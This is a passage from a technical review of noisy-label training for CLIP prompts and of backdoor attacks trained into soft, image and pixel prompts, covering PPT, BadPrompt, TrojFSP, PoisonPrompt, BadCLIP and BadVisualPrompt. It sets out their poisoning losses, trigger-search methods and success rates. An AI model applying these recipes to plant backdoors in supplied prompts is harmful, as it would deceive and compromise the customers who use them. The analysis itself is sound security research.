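Cross-entropy gives the label that the model rated unlikely 19 times as much weight as the one it rated likely. GCE gives it about 2.4 times as much, and MAE gives it no more. However, GCE and MAE also give less weight to correct labels on unusual photographs, which the prompt could have learned from. Researchers rarely use MAE to train classifiers from scratch because training with it is slow, but this is less of a problem with CLIP, whose initial predictions are already good.

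When Pan and colleagues tested CoOp on the pets dataset with half the labels wrong, GCE raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 79.2%. Wu and colleagues, however, reported 73.1% for plain CoOp with the same dataset, noise rate and image encoder. Pan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 50, which probably gave the prompt more time to fit the wrong labels. But the two groups' results for flowers and Caltech101 are within 2 points of each other, so training length may not fully explain the gap on pets.

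Pan and colleagues also prove that MAE gives a lower test loss than cross-entropy in a simplified model of CLIP with two classes. The proof assumes that labels flip at random with a probability of at most one half, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

### Sorting the labels before training

NLPrompt uses cross-entropy for labels that look right and MAE for the rest. It separates them with optimal transport, which matches images to classes with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is low when CLIP rates an image and a class as similar. Each image has the same weight and each class must receive the same total, so with the mapping agency's 160 photographs and ten kinds of land, every class would receive the equivalent of 16 photographs. This keeps too many photographs from going to a class that CLIP predicts too often. If an image's best match agrees with its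 label, NLPrompt treats the label as clean.

NLPrompt correctly sorted labels into clean and wrong only 75% of the time on Caltech101, 62% on flowers and 60% on textures, though this was better than using CLIP's own predictions. Sorting mistakes do less harm than they would if NLPrompt discarded the images whose labels it classified as wrong, because it still trains on them with MAE.

Pan and colleagues measured what each part adds on the flower dataset, averaging over noise rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%:

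| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all images | 79.2 |
| MAE on all images | 85.9 |
| Sort, then cross-entropy on the clean group only | 82.2 |
| Sort, then MAE on the suspect group only | 87.4 |
| Full NLPrompt | 92.0 |

MAE helped most when many labels were wrong. At 70% noise it scored 80.9%, against 57.6% for cross-entropy, but at 10% noise it was about 4 points worse. The fourth row is odd because training on only the suspect images beat training on all images with the same loss. Pan and colleagues take this as support for the sorting, but the suspect group would presumably contain most of the wrong labels. Perhaps it also contained many correctly labelled images that were hard for CLIP and therefore useful.

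### Small disturbances in images and text

Images and captions can also mislead a prompt. In *ANPrompt*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study what they call weak semantic perturbations, such as a cluttered background or a caption that compares a cat to a small tiger. Their method mixes two descriptions of the same class, giving the second a weight of 0.001, and groups the resulting text features into clusters. It adds the cluster centres to the trainable prompt vectors and inserts the result into deeper layers of both encoders. An extra loss keeps the predictions from the disturbed features consistent with each other.

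Across 11 datasets, ANPrompt's harmonic mean of accuracy on classes seen in training and on new classes was 81.7%, half a point above the best earlier method. Removing all three of its components lowered the mean by 0.8 points. The whole gain on new classes came from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, and the average over the other ten datasets fell slightly. Gao and colleagues did not train on wrong labels or disturb the test images, so their results are evidence about generalisation and don't show how well the prompt withstands corrupted data.

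### What the 2026 studies change

In *Seeing is Believing*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that fixing the encoders leaves a few prompt vectors to do all the adapting, which makes them "highly exposed to noisy gradients". Wu and colleagues' experiments don't support training more of CLIP in response, since training the text encoder made the damage worse. But learned prompts are still clearly vulnerable to label errors. Geng, Li and colleagues address this by letting the prompt draw on features of each image, which stay the same when the image's label is wrong.

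Li, Qi and colleagues make a smaller change, applying the softmax twice so that the loss has an upper limit and the gradient approaches zero when CLIP is almost certain that the label is wrong. With 40% of labels randomly wrong, this raised average accuracy on nine datasets from 78.1% to 81.1%. They trained on full datasets, so plain CoOp had many more correct examples to learn from than in few-shot training.

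*Model the Annotation, Not the Noise* (Geng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead models how the errors arise. It estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each class is to be the true one. Suppose the prompt gives a photograph a 95% chance of showing pasture and a 5% chance of showing forest, but its label is "forest". If annotators label 90% of forests and 10% of pastures as forest, the chance that the photograph shows forest is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. Training then uses 32% forest and 68% pasture as the label.

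With half the pet labels changed to similar breeds, this method scored 89.5%. The best earlier result was 79.3%, from *Noise-aware few-shot learning through bi-directional multi-view prompt alignment* (2026), which uses several prompts to separate clean labels from wrong ones. Plain CoOp scored 38.7%, but that figure is identical to Pan and colleagues' result after 200 epochs, while Geng, Bao and colleagues say they train for 50. Part of the gap to CoOp may therefore come from the difference in training length.

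### Errors that pull in one direction

CoOp loses more accuracy when the wrong labels follow a pattern than when they are random. Pan and colleagues compared random errors with errors that always mislabel a given class as the same other class. With half the labels wrong, CoOp scored 70.1% on the flowers dataset when the errors were random and 42.6% when they followed the pattern. On Caltech101, Li, Qi and colleagues found that CoOp scored 80.0% even with 80% of labels wrong at random, but only 63.2% with 40% wrong in a pattern. Their double softmax reached about 94% in both cases.

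The effect of label errors depends on their direction as well as their number. Suppose the agency has 16 photographs of factories that CLIP encodes almost identically, and four have wrong labels. If those labels are "forest", "river", "pasture" and "highway", each one raises the score of its own class and slightly lowers the other three, so the errors partly cancel. If all four are "forest", their effects add up, and the sensitivity formula gives a larger total change in the gradient towards "forest" for the same number of altered examples.

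If the prompt is flexible enough, cross-entropy training makes the predicted probabilities match the label shares. "Factory" gets 75% in both cases, while its nearest rival gets 6.25% in the first and 25% in the second. The odds of "factory" over that rival are therefore 12:1 in the first case and 3:1 in the second. Because CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, these odds correspond to similarity gaps of about 0.025 and 0.011. A new factory photograph that is 0.015 closer to "forest" than usual would still be classified as a factory in the first case, but as forest in the second.

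Robustness to scattered label errors therefore does not establish robustness to errors an attacker chooses. Good results on patterned errors don't establish it either, because an attacker can also choose which photographs to alter and can add a trigger. These studies measured only clean accuracy, not the ASR. The robust losses and NLPrompt's sorting also depend on CLIP's prediction differing from a wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, CLIP's prediction will usually match the label, so these methods are unlikely to reduce the poisoned photograph's influence.

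## Backdoors trained into language-model prompts

A prompt supplier runs the training, unlike the attackers in *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent*, and can put the attack's goal directly into the loss. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who trains a soft prompt for a well-known language model, uploads it to a public site and waits for others to load it into their own clean copy of the model. In *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a customer sends a small dataset to a service provider and gets back a backdoored prompt.

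*LMSanitator* (2023), which studies backdoors in the backbone, argues that this scenario is unrealistic because people with few resources can train their own prompts, so they have little reason to download one, and because the supplier needs the customer's data or something close to it. But *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) points out that people already trade prompts in online marketplaces. The experiments below measure only what happens when customers use supplied prompts, not how often they do so.

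### One loss for two tasks

Du and colleagues turn classification into filling in a blank. The model receives the soft prompt, a film review and an unfinished phrase, and predicts the missing word. A fixed list then maps label words to classes, such as "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The supplier wants the model to predict "great" whenever the review contains the trigger, however negative the review is.

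To get both behaviours, the supplier adds two losses together:

$$\min_{p}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}L(x,y;p)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}L(x\oplus t,\,y_{\text{target}};p)$$

C contains the clean examples, and B contains examples from classes other than the target. The symbol ⊕ means inserting the trigger t into the text x. Training changes only the prompt p. The first term trains it on the ordinary task, the second trains it to give the target label when the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

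Du and colleagues define the second term as the number of failed attacks and weight it the same as the first. A count has no useful gradient, so training must use a different objective. They describe training as ordinary supervised learning on the clean and poisoned examples together. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, this amounts to λ = 0.1.

Such a small weight can be enough because a clean example has little effect on the prompt once the model classifies it correctly. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 95% on 100 clean reviews and on 10 reviews with the trigger and a false label. The errors total 100 × 0.05 = 5 on the clean reviews and 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on the poisoned ones. The poisoned reviews therefore have more influence on the next update to the prompt, unless the clean gradients are much more closely aligned than the poisoned ones.

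A learned prompt can also influence how a language model processes its input more than a CoOp prompt can in CLIP, because the prompt and the input text go through the same layers. Attention lets each position in the sequence draw on information from the others, so the prompt vectors can change how the network processes the trigger word. In federated prompt learning, the setting of FedPrompt, a malicious client can minimise the same loss on its own copy of the prompt.

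Du and colleagues fix the trigger in advance. In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) choose it from candidates generated from the training data, while Yao and colleagues search the vocabulary for it during training. The only dataset common to all three attacks is SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| On SST-2 | PPT | BadPrompt | PoisonPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
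| What training changes | Soft prompt | Soft prompt and backbone | Soft prompt |
| Model | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | LLaMA-7B |
| Training examples | 60,613 | 32 | Not stated |
| Poisoned examples | 10% | 2 to 10 of the 32 | 5% |
| ASR | 100% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 92.0% | 95.4% |

The attack success rates (ASRs) are not strictly comparable. Cai and colleagues measure the share of correctly classified sentences that the model gets wrong after they insert a trigger, while Yao and colleagues count the model's answers that come from a chosen set of non-label words.

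### PPT: a fixed trigger word

Du and colleagues trained prompts of 20 vectors for the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three language models from 2018 and 2019. These models use vectors of length 768, so each prompt had 15,360 trainable numbers. The trigger was a two-letter string at the start of the text, chosen because it would hardly ever appear by accident. Training creates a shortcut from this string to the target label word.

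The experiments covered eight datasets of film reviews, offensive language, spam and questions about pairs of sentences, with 2,240 to 94,267 training examples each. With 10% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.2% in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On the six datasets with single texts, clean prompts had an ASR of at most 10.5%, and poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most about 1 point.

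The attack's results were less impressive on the two sentence-pair datasets, QNLI and RTE. On RTE, a clean RoBERTa prompt already had an attack success rate of 43.8%, so poisoning added only about 55 points to reach 99.3%. T5's clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4% on QNLI and from 76.5% to 70.8% on RTE. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice these drops.

With this much data, the trigger's wording and position made almost no difference, so the supplier has little to gain from searching for a better one. On SST-2, four other rare strings had attack success rates between 99.1% and 99.8%, and moving the original trigger to the end of the sentence or to a random position left the rate at 100%.

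The number of poisoned examples mattered much more. Du and colleagues found that the attack still worked well on SST-2 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 300 examples, but below that the ASR fell quickly:

| Poisoned examples added to SST-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 (0.1%) | 16.9% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| About 120 (0.2%) | 55.8% | 11.4% | 71.9% |
| About 180 (0.3%) | 86.4% | 21.3% | 99.2% |

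At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack success rates (ASRs) are only 2 to 6 points above those of clean prompts. Longer prompts raised the ASR at intermediate poisoning rates. At 0.2%, using 50 vectors instead of 20 raised it to 71.7% for BERT, 81.5% for RoBERTa and 93.1% for T5. At the default rate of 10%, even a prompt of one vector had an ASR of 99%.

If Du and colleagues trained on the merged dataset in the ordinary way, as they describe, the supplier trained the prompt just as an unsuspecting victim would have with the same data. An attacker who could do no more than add a few hundred mislabelled reviews with the trigger to SST-2 should then get much the same backdoor, provided the victim used similar training settings.

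A prompt can also contain several backdoors. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five classes, Du and colleagues trained one prompt with five triggers, one for each class, and the average ASR was above 99% for every model. Accuracy fell by half a point for BERT and from 55.1% to 42.0% for T5, so their conclusion that the triggers did not damage accuracy is roughly true for BERT but not for T5.

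The objection that a supplier needs the customer's data is partly right. When Du and colleagues trained backdoored prompts on SST-2 and used them on longer film reviews from IMDb, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98% for T5, 73% for BERT and only 31% for RoBERTa. Accuracy was between 68% and 87%, compared with 91% to 94% for clean prompts trained on IMDb. On spam and offensive language, prompts trained on SST-2 kept ASRs of at least 83%, but their accuracy ranged from 18% to 70%. The backdoor transferred to other tasks better than the prompts' accuracy did, and a customer would have no reason to keep a prompt that usually misclassifies spam.

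Du and colleagues also say that poisoning a prompt is more effective than attacks that tune every parameter of the model. They did not run such an attack for comparison, so their results do not show whether a backdoor is easier to plant when there are few trainable parameters.

### Why few-shot data broke earlier attacks

Cai and colleagues tested four older backdoor attacks on five datasets, with only 16 training examples per class. Four of the datasets had two classes, and so 32 training examples each. TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types, had 96. A supplier who added 300 poisoned examples to any of these training sets would outnumber the clean ones.

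Two of the attacks, EP and LWS, had the highest attack success rates, but their clean accuracy was close to guessing, at around 50% on the two-class datasets and 20% on TREC. A model that gives nearly every input the target label would produce the same numbers. The other two, BadNet and RIPPLES, started with fairly good clean accuracy but lost much of it as Cai and colleagues poisoned more examples.

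Zheng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the balance between classes. If m is the number of clean examples per class, n the number of classes and α the share of examples outside the target class that the attacker copies and relabels, the target class ends up with

$$m+m\alpha(n-1)$$

examples, while every other class still has m. With 16 examples in each of two classes and eight poisoned copies, the target class has 24. With six classes and the same α of one half, it would have 56 against 16, and the prompt learns to favour the target class even when there is no trigger.

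The imbalance itself does not depend on m. PPT had the same imbalance in principle, but even a tiny α still gave it hundreds of triggered sentences to train on. With α at 10%, Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 35.4% on few-shot SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. PPT had reached 100% at the same rate on the full dataset, though with a smaller model and probably a different kind of trigger.

Poisoning 10% of 16 training sentences affects only one or two of them, and training can fit their false labels using the trigger or any other word they contain. Across thousands of poisoned sentences, the trigger is the only thing they reliably share. This explanation fits another result from Zheng and colleagues, who found that a backdoored prompt of 20 vectors had a loss 50% to 85% higher on test sentences than on its training sentences.

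### BadPrompt: a list of candidate triggers

Cai and colleagues try to make each poisoned sentence more effective by choosing triggers that a clean model already associates with the target label. They first train a clean model, then draw random combinations of words from each training sentence in the target class. They feed each combination to the model by itself and keep the ones that get the highest probability for the target label. For a positive target, these would tend to be words of praise.

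Some of the resulting triggers resemble ordinary sentences from other classes, and training on them would teach the model to misclassify clean text. To remove these, Cai and colleagues compare the model's internal vector for each candidate trigger with the average vector of the sentences outside the target class, and keep the candidates with the lowest cosine similarity, usually about 20.

The last step chooses a trigger for each sentence. Write e_i for the vector of candidate i, e_j for the vector of sentence j, and [e_i; e_j] for the two joined end to end. With a trainable vector u, the probability of choosing candidate i for sentence j is

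$$\alpha_i^{(j)}=\frac{\exp\big([e_i;e_j]\cdot u\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big([e_k;e_j]\cdot u\big)}$$

Choosing a single trigger has no useful gradient, because a small change in u either leaves the choice the same or switches it abruptly to another trigger. Cai and colleagues therefore train with a weighted mixture of all the candidate vectors. They compute the weights with the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the scores to imitate drawing one candidate at random while remaining differentiable.

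As printed, the formula gives every sentence the same probabilities. The dot product splits into one part that depends only on the candidate and another that depends only on the sentence. The sentence part is the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The released code may differ. If it follows the formula, the method learns which candidates are best overall, and only the noise makes the choice vary between sentences.

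Cai and colleagues train the backbone, RoBERTa-large, as well as the prompt, minimising the joint loss over the parameters of both, as Zheng and colleagues also point out. The supplier starts with a clean backbone but delivers an altered one. A customer could detect the change by comparing the weights with the official release, and could apply methods designed to remove backdoors from models to the altered backbone. Cai and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the backbone fixed, so their results do not show that a prompt alone could hold the backdoor.

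BadPrompt attacks two ways of training continuous prompts: P-tuning, which generates the prompt vectors with a small extra network, and DART, which trains them without one. On DART, poisoning 2 of the 32 training examples was enough to achieve an attack success rate above 97% on three of the datasets. The sum of attack success rate and clean accuracy was 18 to 29 points higher for BadPrompt than for the best older attack on the two-class datasets, and 3 points higher on TREC.

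An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, shows how much the choice of trigger matters here. These are averages over the five datasets:

| How the trigger is chosen | DART: clean accuracy | DART: ASR | P-tuning: clean accuracy | P-tuning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 85.2% | 80.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Always the top candidate | 84.3% | 87.1% | 83.4% | 85.8% |
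| Learned choice, confusing candidates kept | 81.0% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 88.4% |
| Full BadPrompt | 89.1% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 96.2% |

The learned choice raised the average ASR by 8 to 10 points over always using the top candidate, and removing the confusing candidates raised both numbers. The gain was uneven. For DART, the top candidate alone had an ASR of 97.0% on SST-2, nearly the same as the full method, but on MR, another set of film reviews, it had 72.0% against the full method's 97.1%. One row may contain a copying error, since random choice has exactly the same accuracy and ASR on SST-2 for both prompt methods.

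How much of the ASR comes from poisoning is less clear. If someone adds several words of praise to a negative review, an unpoisoned model may well classify it as positive. The ablation compares only poisoned models, so it does not separate this effect from the backdoor. PPT avoids the problem by using a meaningless trigger, which should have little effect on an unpoisoned model.

TrojFSP provides better evidence that few-shot data can be enough to plant a backdoor in the prompt alone. Zheng and colleagues keep the backbone fixed and give the clean examples of the target class a lower weight, β, chosen so that β + α(n − 1) = 1. In the case with eight poisoned copies, β is one half and both classes again count as 16 examples. To reduce overfitting, they train the backdoor into only the prompt vector that matters least for clean accuracy. An extra loss raises the model's attention to that vector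 when the trigger is present and lowers it otherwise.

Zheng and colleagues use an unusual sentence structure as the trigger instead of a word. They report attack success rates above 99% with little loss of clean accuracy on RoBERTa-large, T5-base and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Restricting the backdoor to fewer numbers helped their attack, whereas a longer prompt helped PPT at low poisoning rates. The results may differ because PPT had plenty of clean data to prevent overfitting.

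### PoisonPrompt: searching for the trigger by gradient

Yao and colleagues treat the trigger as something to optimise along with the prompt. In the notation used above, their problem is

$$\min_{t}\;L_b\big(p^*(t),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^*(t)\in\arg\min_{p}\;L_p(p,\,t)$$

In the inner problem, the supplier trains the prompt on the whole training set, 5% of which contains the current trigger. In the outer problem, the supplier searches for the trigger that minimizes the backdoor loss L_b on that prompt. Data poisoning has the same two-level form, but here the supplier controls both levels and can alternate between updating the prompt for some steps and improving the trigger. The backbone stays fixed throughout.

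The trigger is harder to update than the prompt because it consists of real words. Training can adjust a soft prompt vector slightly in any direction, but a small step from one word's vector usually doesn't reach another word. Trying every alternative would work in principle, but LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so testing all the replacements for one trigger token would take 32,000 runs of the model on every batch of text.

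Yao and colleagues use a shortcut from HotFlip, an earlier method for attacking text classifiers. Backpropagation already gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector of the current trigger token. If another token replaces it, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_b\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e}L_b$$

where e_old and e_new are the vectors of the two tokens. One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, because each estimate then needs only a dot product.

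Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. The current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). A token at (−0.4, 0.6) differs from the current one by (−0.6, 0.5), so the formula predicts a change of −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8. For a token at (0.6, 0.5), the prediction is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and for one at (0.3, −0.5) it is 0.05 + 0.6 = +0.65. The token at (−0.4, 0.6) looks best because its predicted change is the lowest.

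Like the influence formula, this is a straight-line estimate, so it can be badly wrong for a jump as large as replacing a word. Yao and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist candidates. They then insert each shortlisted candidate into real examples, measure its ASR and keep the best. The same kind of search can choose the words of a prompt written in ordinary tokens. They also attacked prompts of this type, using a method called AutoPrompt.

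Yao and colleagues also chose an easier target than the other two attacks, which make the model predict the label word of another class. They take the words to which the model already gives the highest probability in the blank, remove the label words and train the trigger to produce one of the rest. An unpoisoned prompt might therefore also produce some of these words. They do not report how often it does, so their ASRs have no baseline.

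The experiments covered BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B on six datasets of reviews, news topics and sentence pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% in every case. With P-Tuning v2, which inserts trained vectors at every layer, LLaMA had an ASR of 100% on all six datasets and a clean accuracy between 87.7% and 95.4%. Prompts made of four real tokens did worse. With these, LLaMA had an ASR of 93.2% but a clean accuracy of only 46.5% on MNLI, a three-class test of whether one sentence follows from another. Backdoored prompts lost less than 10 points of accuracy compared with clean prompts in every case, and soft prompts lost less than prompts made of real tokens.

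Yao and colleagues did not compare the trigger found by their gradient search with a random or fixed word, so these results do not show what the search adds. When they varied the trigger's length, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% while accuracy fell slightly. PPT reached an ASR of almost 100% on SST-2 and IMDb with a fixed string, so a search may have had little room to improve the ASR at a 5% poisoning rate. A search could still help when very few examples are poisoned, as the choice of trigger did in BadPrompt, or when prompts are made of real words, which are harder to adjust.

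### Tests on later models

The models in these three papers appeared between 2018 and early 2023, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. A short literature search found no replication of PPT, BadPrompt or PoisonPrompt on later models. Zheng and colleagues came closest to a retest when they compared TrojFSP with earlier prompt backdoors. They claim ASRs 9% to 48% higher for TrojFSP, but the newest model they used, GPT-J, dates from 2021. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) includes Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its data-poisoning tests use other attacks.

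*TrojLLM* (2023) builds poisoned prompts out of ordinary words without access to the model's weights, and its tests included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) uses the prompt itself as the trigger and keeps the training labels correct, but it plants the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

*BadTemplate* (2026) requires no training. It hides an instruction in the chat template, the file that formats a user's message before the model receives it. Across six open and three closed models, the ASR was as high as 100%. The attack relies on the model's ability to follow written instructions, so the result does not show whether a poisoned soft prompt would work as well on a current model as PPT did on BERT.

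## Backdoors trained into image and audio prompts

Yao and colleagues had to search for trigger words for their language models because a small step from one word's vector rarely reaches another word. Images and audio are easier to attack. A pixel can become slightly brighter and still be valid, so gradient descent can adjust the trigger just as it adjusts a soft prompt. In most attacks on image prompts, a prompt supplier trains the trigger and the prompt together and keeps the trigger too faint for people to notice.

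### Training a trigger and a prompt together

The trigger is usually a pattern of noise, δ, with one number for every colour value in the picture. The supplier adds the same pattern to every picture that should activate the backdoor. Training minimises the joint loss that suppliers use on language models, but it now adjusts δ as well as the prompt p:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}L(x,y;p)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}L(x+\delta,\,y_{\text{target}};p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } j$$

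The bound ε keeps the trigger faint, like the pixel limit in *Witches' Brew*.

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps of one such attack. In each round, the supplier runs a batch of clean pictures and a batch with the trigger through the fixed encoders, then uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to the prompt and the trigger. The supplier moves each against its gradient and clips any trigger value that exceeds ε. If ε is 4 and a step takes one value from 3.5 to 4.7, the supplier sets it back to 4. The clean pictures affect only the prompt, because they do not contain the trigger.

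Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that changing one value by a single step shifts the log-odds of "forest" by 0.00001. If every value moves 4 steps in the direction that favours "forest", a linear estimate puts the total shift at about 6, which raises the odds of "forest" from 1:400 to about even. A real trigger has a smaller effect because the same pattern has to work on every picture, and the best direction for each value varies between pictures.

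Faint noise also has the drawback that adding it to a whole photograph normally requires access to the image file. With a coloured square, an attacker could paint it on a factory roof and wait for a satellite to photograph it.

### What the trigger can do without the prompt

An optimised noise trigger makes the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret. Training may have taught the poisoned prompt to respond to the noise, or the noise may fool the unmodified model without any backdoor. Noise that fools an unmodified model on many different images is called a universal adversarial perturbation.

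Suppose a supplier gives the mapping agency a poisoned prompt with an ASR of 99%, and the same noise has an ASR of 70% with a clean prompt. Measured against this trigger-only baseline, the poisoned prompt accounts for only 29 of the 99 points, so replacing it with a clean prompt would still leave the agency with an ASR of 70%.

This baseline can still underestimate the effect of noise alone. The supplier trained the noise to work with the poisoned prompt, so noise trained against a clean prompt might more often fool a model that uses the clean prompt.

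### BadCLIP: a prompt that changes with the picture

In CoOp, a trigger can only work by changing the picture's feature vector. *BadCLIP*, by Bai, Gao and colleagues, removes this limit with a prompt that depends on the picture, an idea taken from CoCoOp. A small two-layer network takes CLIP's feature vector for the picture and produces four context vectors, which go in front of every class name. When the trigger noise changes the picture's feature vector, it also changes the context vectors, which in turn change the text features of all the classes.

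The supplier trains this small network, not a fixed set of vectors. Bai and colleagues give the clean loss and the backdoor loss equal weight and set ε to 4. They found that training the noise and the network together from the start gave worse results, so they warm up by training only the noise for three epochs while the network keeps its random starting values. Then they train both for ten epochs. Each step updates the network using the current noise, and the noise using the current network.

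The warm-up mainly improves clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that leaving it out lowered the harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar and new classes from 74.0% to 71.9%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 99%.

The main experiments used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and 11 datasets, including general objects, pets, cars, food, textures and satellite photographs. Bai and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two halves and trained on 16 pictures per class from one half. They then tested the prompt on both halves. These are the averages over the 11 datasets:

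| Prompt | Trained classes: clean accuracy | Trained classes: ASR | New classes: clean accuracy | New classes: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 69.3% | not reported | 74.2% | not reported |
| CoOp | 82.7% | not reported | 63.2% | not reported |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | not reported | 71.7% | not reported |
| BadCLIP | 79.6% | 99.5% | 69.9% | 99.0% |
| BadCLIP with fixed context vectors | 76.2% | 95.3% | 62.7% | 2.2% |

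On the trained classes, the attack success rate was above 99% for nine of the 11 datasets and at least 98.7% for the other two. On new classes, the lowest rate was 96.9%, for textures. Clean accuracy was on average within 2 points of CoCoOp's, but the gap was much larger on some datasets. On new pet breeds, the poisoned prompt scored 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp and 97.3% for a handwritten prompt. A customer who compared these scores would have good reason to reject the poisoned prompt.

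The supplier does not need much data. Bai and colleagues tried smaller training sets on three of the datasets. With one picture per class, the harmonic mean of the ASRs on trained and new classes was between 88.3% and 98.0%, and with four it was above 98.6% on all three datasets. The attack also worked on two versions of OpenCLIP, a CLIP model with different pretraining data, with ASRs of 98.8% and 99.9%.

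Bai and colleagues could make the noise even fainter, reducing ε from 4 to 1, with hardly any change in the results. The results got worse only when ε fell below 1. At ε = 4, the average difference they measured between clean and triggered pictures corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 out of 255 in each colour value.

### How far the backdoor transfers

A supplier may not have the customer's data, so Bai and colleagues also trained the prompt on ImageNet and tested it on the other ten datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on nine of them and 99.8% on the textures dataset. Clean accuracy averaged 65.3%, about the same as a handwritten prompt (65.0%) and CoCoOp (65.7%). On four variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and other unusual pictures, the ASR was at least 99.7%.

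These transfer results depend on which classes the user lists, because CLIP can only choose among those. The target in the transfer tests was the first class of the training set, which for ImageNet is a kind of fish. Bai and colleagues presumably added the fish to the list when they tested the prompt on food or cars. A customer sorting photographs of food would have no reason to do so. The results show that the trigger and the small network still work together on unfamiliar pictures, but an attack on a real customer would need a target on the customer's list.

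With fixed context vectors, as in CoOp, instead of image-dependent ones, the attack still had an ASR of 95.3% on the trained classes but only 2.2% on new ones (last row of the table). This may be because training only has to make the target score higher than the other classes in the training set. Noise can do this by moving images away from those classes without moving them much closer to the target. New classes would then still score higher than the target.

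Bai and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring CLIP's similarity score between a picture and the target's description. They independently varied whether the image encoder and the small network received the clean or the triggered picture. Average similarity was highest when both received the triggered picture, so the changed text features contribute to the attack as well as the changed image features.

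However, they ran this comparison only within the poisoned system. Bai and colleagues do not report how often the finished trigger works on CLIP with a clean prompt, so the 99.5% has no trigger-only baseline. This gap is serious because, in the version with fixed vectors, the picture's feature vector comes entirely from CLIP's unmodified image encoder, and the noise must already change it enough to separate triggered pictures from clean ones. CLIP with a clean prompt might therefore misclassify many triggered pictures too.

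Liang and colleagues describe a different attack with the same name. It poisons training data and alters the whole CLIP model, so its results do not show what a poisoned prompt can do to an unaltered model.

### BadVisualPrompt: triggers and prompts in the same picture

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the trigger-only baseline that *BadCLIP* lacks. Its attack, BadVisualPrompt, targets prompts made of pixels. The usual prompt is a 30-pixel-wide frame around the edge of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Training can change the frame's 69,840 colour values, and the user adds the same frame to every picture before giving it to the fixed model.

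The standard trigger is a small black and white patch in the bottom right corner, which the supplier does not optimise. Huang and colleagues tested it on four backbones, CLIP and three image classifiers (a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Big Transfer, and a ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs). The training sets were much larger than those used in few-shot training. For CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the data meant adding the patch and a false label to about 2,500 pictures.

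With this fixed patch, the poisoned prompts had ASRs of at least 99.5% for all four models on CIFAR-10, satellite photographs and house numbers. With clean prompts, the same patch had an ASR of 9.3% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues count pictures that already belong to the target class when they calculate the ASR, so a patch with no effect would score about 10%. The poisoned prompts therefore account for nearly all of the other 90 points.

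Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most cases, but it dropped from 72.0% to 68.8% for the Instagram model on house numbers. Some of these prompts were of limited use to begin with. The ResNet-50 classified only 55% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93% for CLIP.

Huang and colleagues also varied the attack's settings:

- **Poisoning rate:** In most cases, poisoning more than 3% of the data brought no further gain.
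- **Trigger size:** A patch of 2 by 2 pixels, measured before the picture is enlarged, was usually big enough. CLIP was an exception on satellite photographs, where a black and white patch of this size had an ASR of 13.8% but an all-white one had 98.7%.
- **Number of targets:** One prompt could contain three backdoors, each with a patch in a different position. The average ASR was above 95% in all but one case. For the ResNet-50 on satellite photographs it was 78.5%, mainly because one of the three backdoors worked only 47% of the time.

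The trigger's position mattered much more than it usually does in attacks on whole models. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50, a 4-by-4-pixel trigger had an attack success rate of 100% when it overlapped the frame, 84.1% when it was 26 pixels away, and 17.8% when it was 54 pixels away. Prompts shaped like a stripe or a square patch showed the same pattern.

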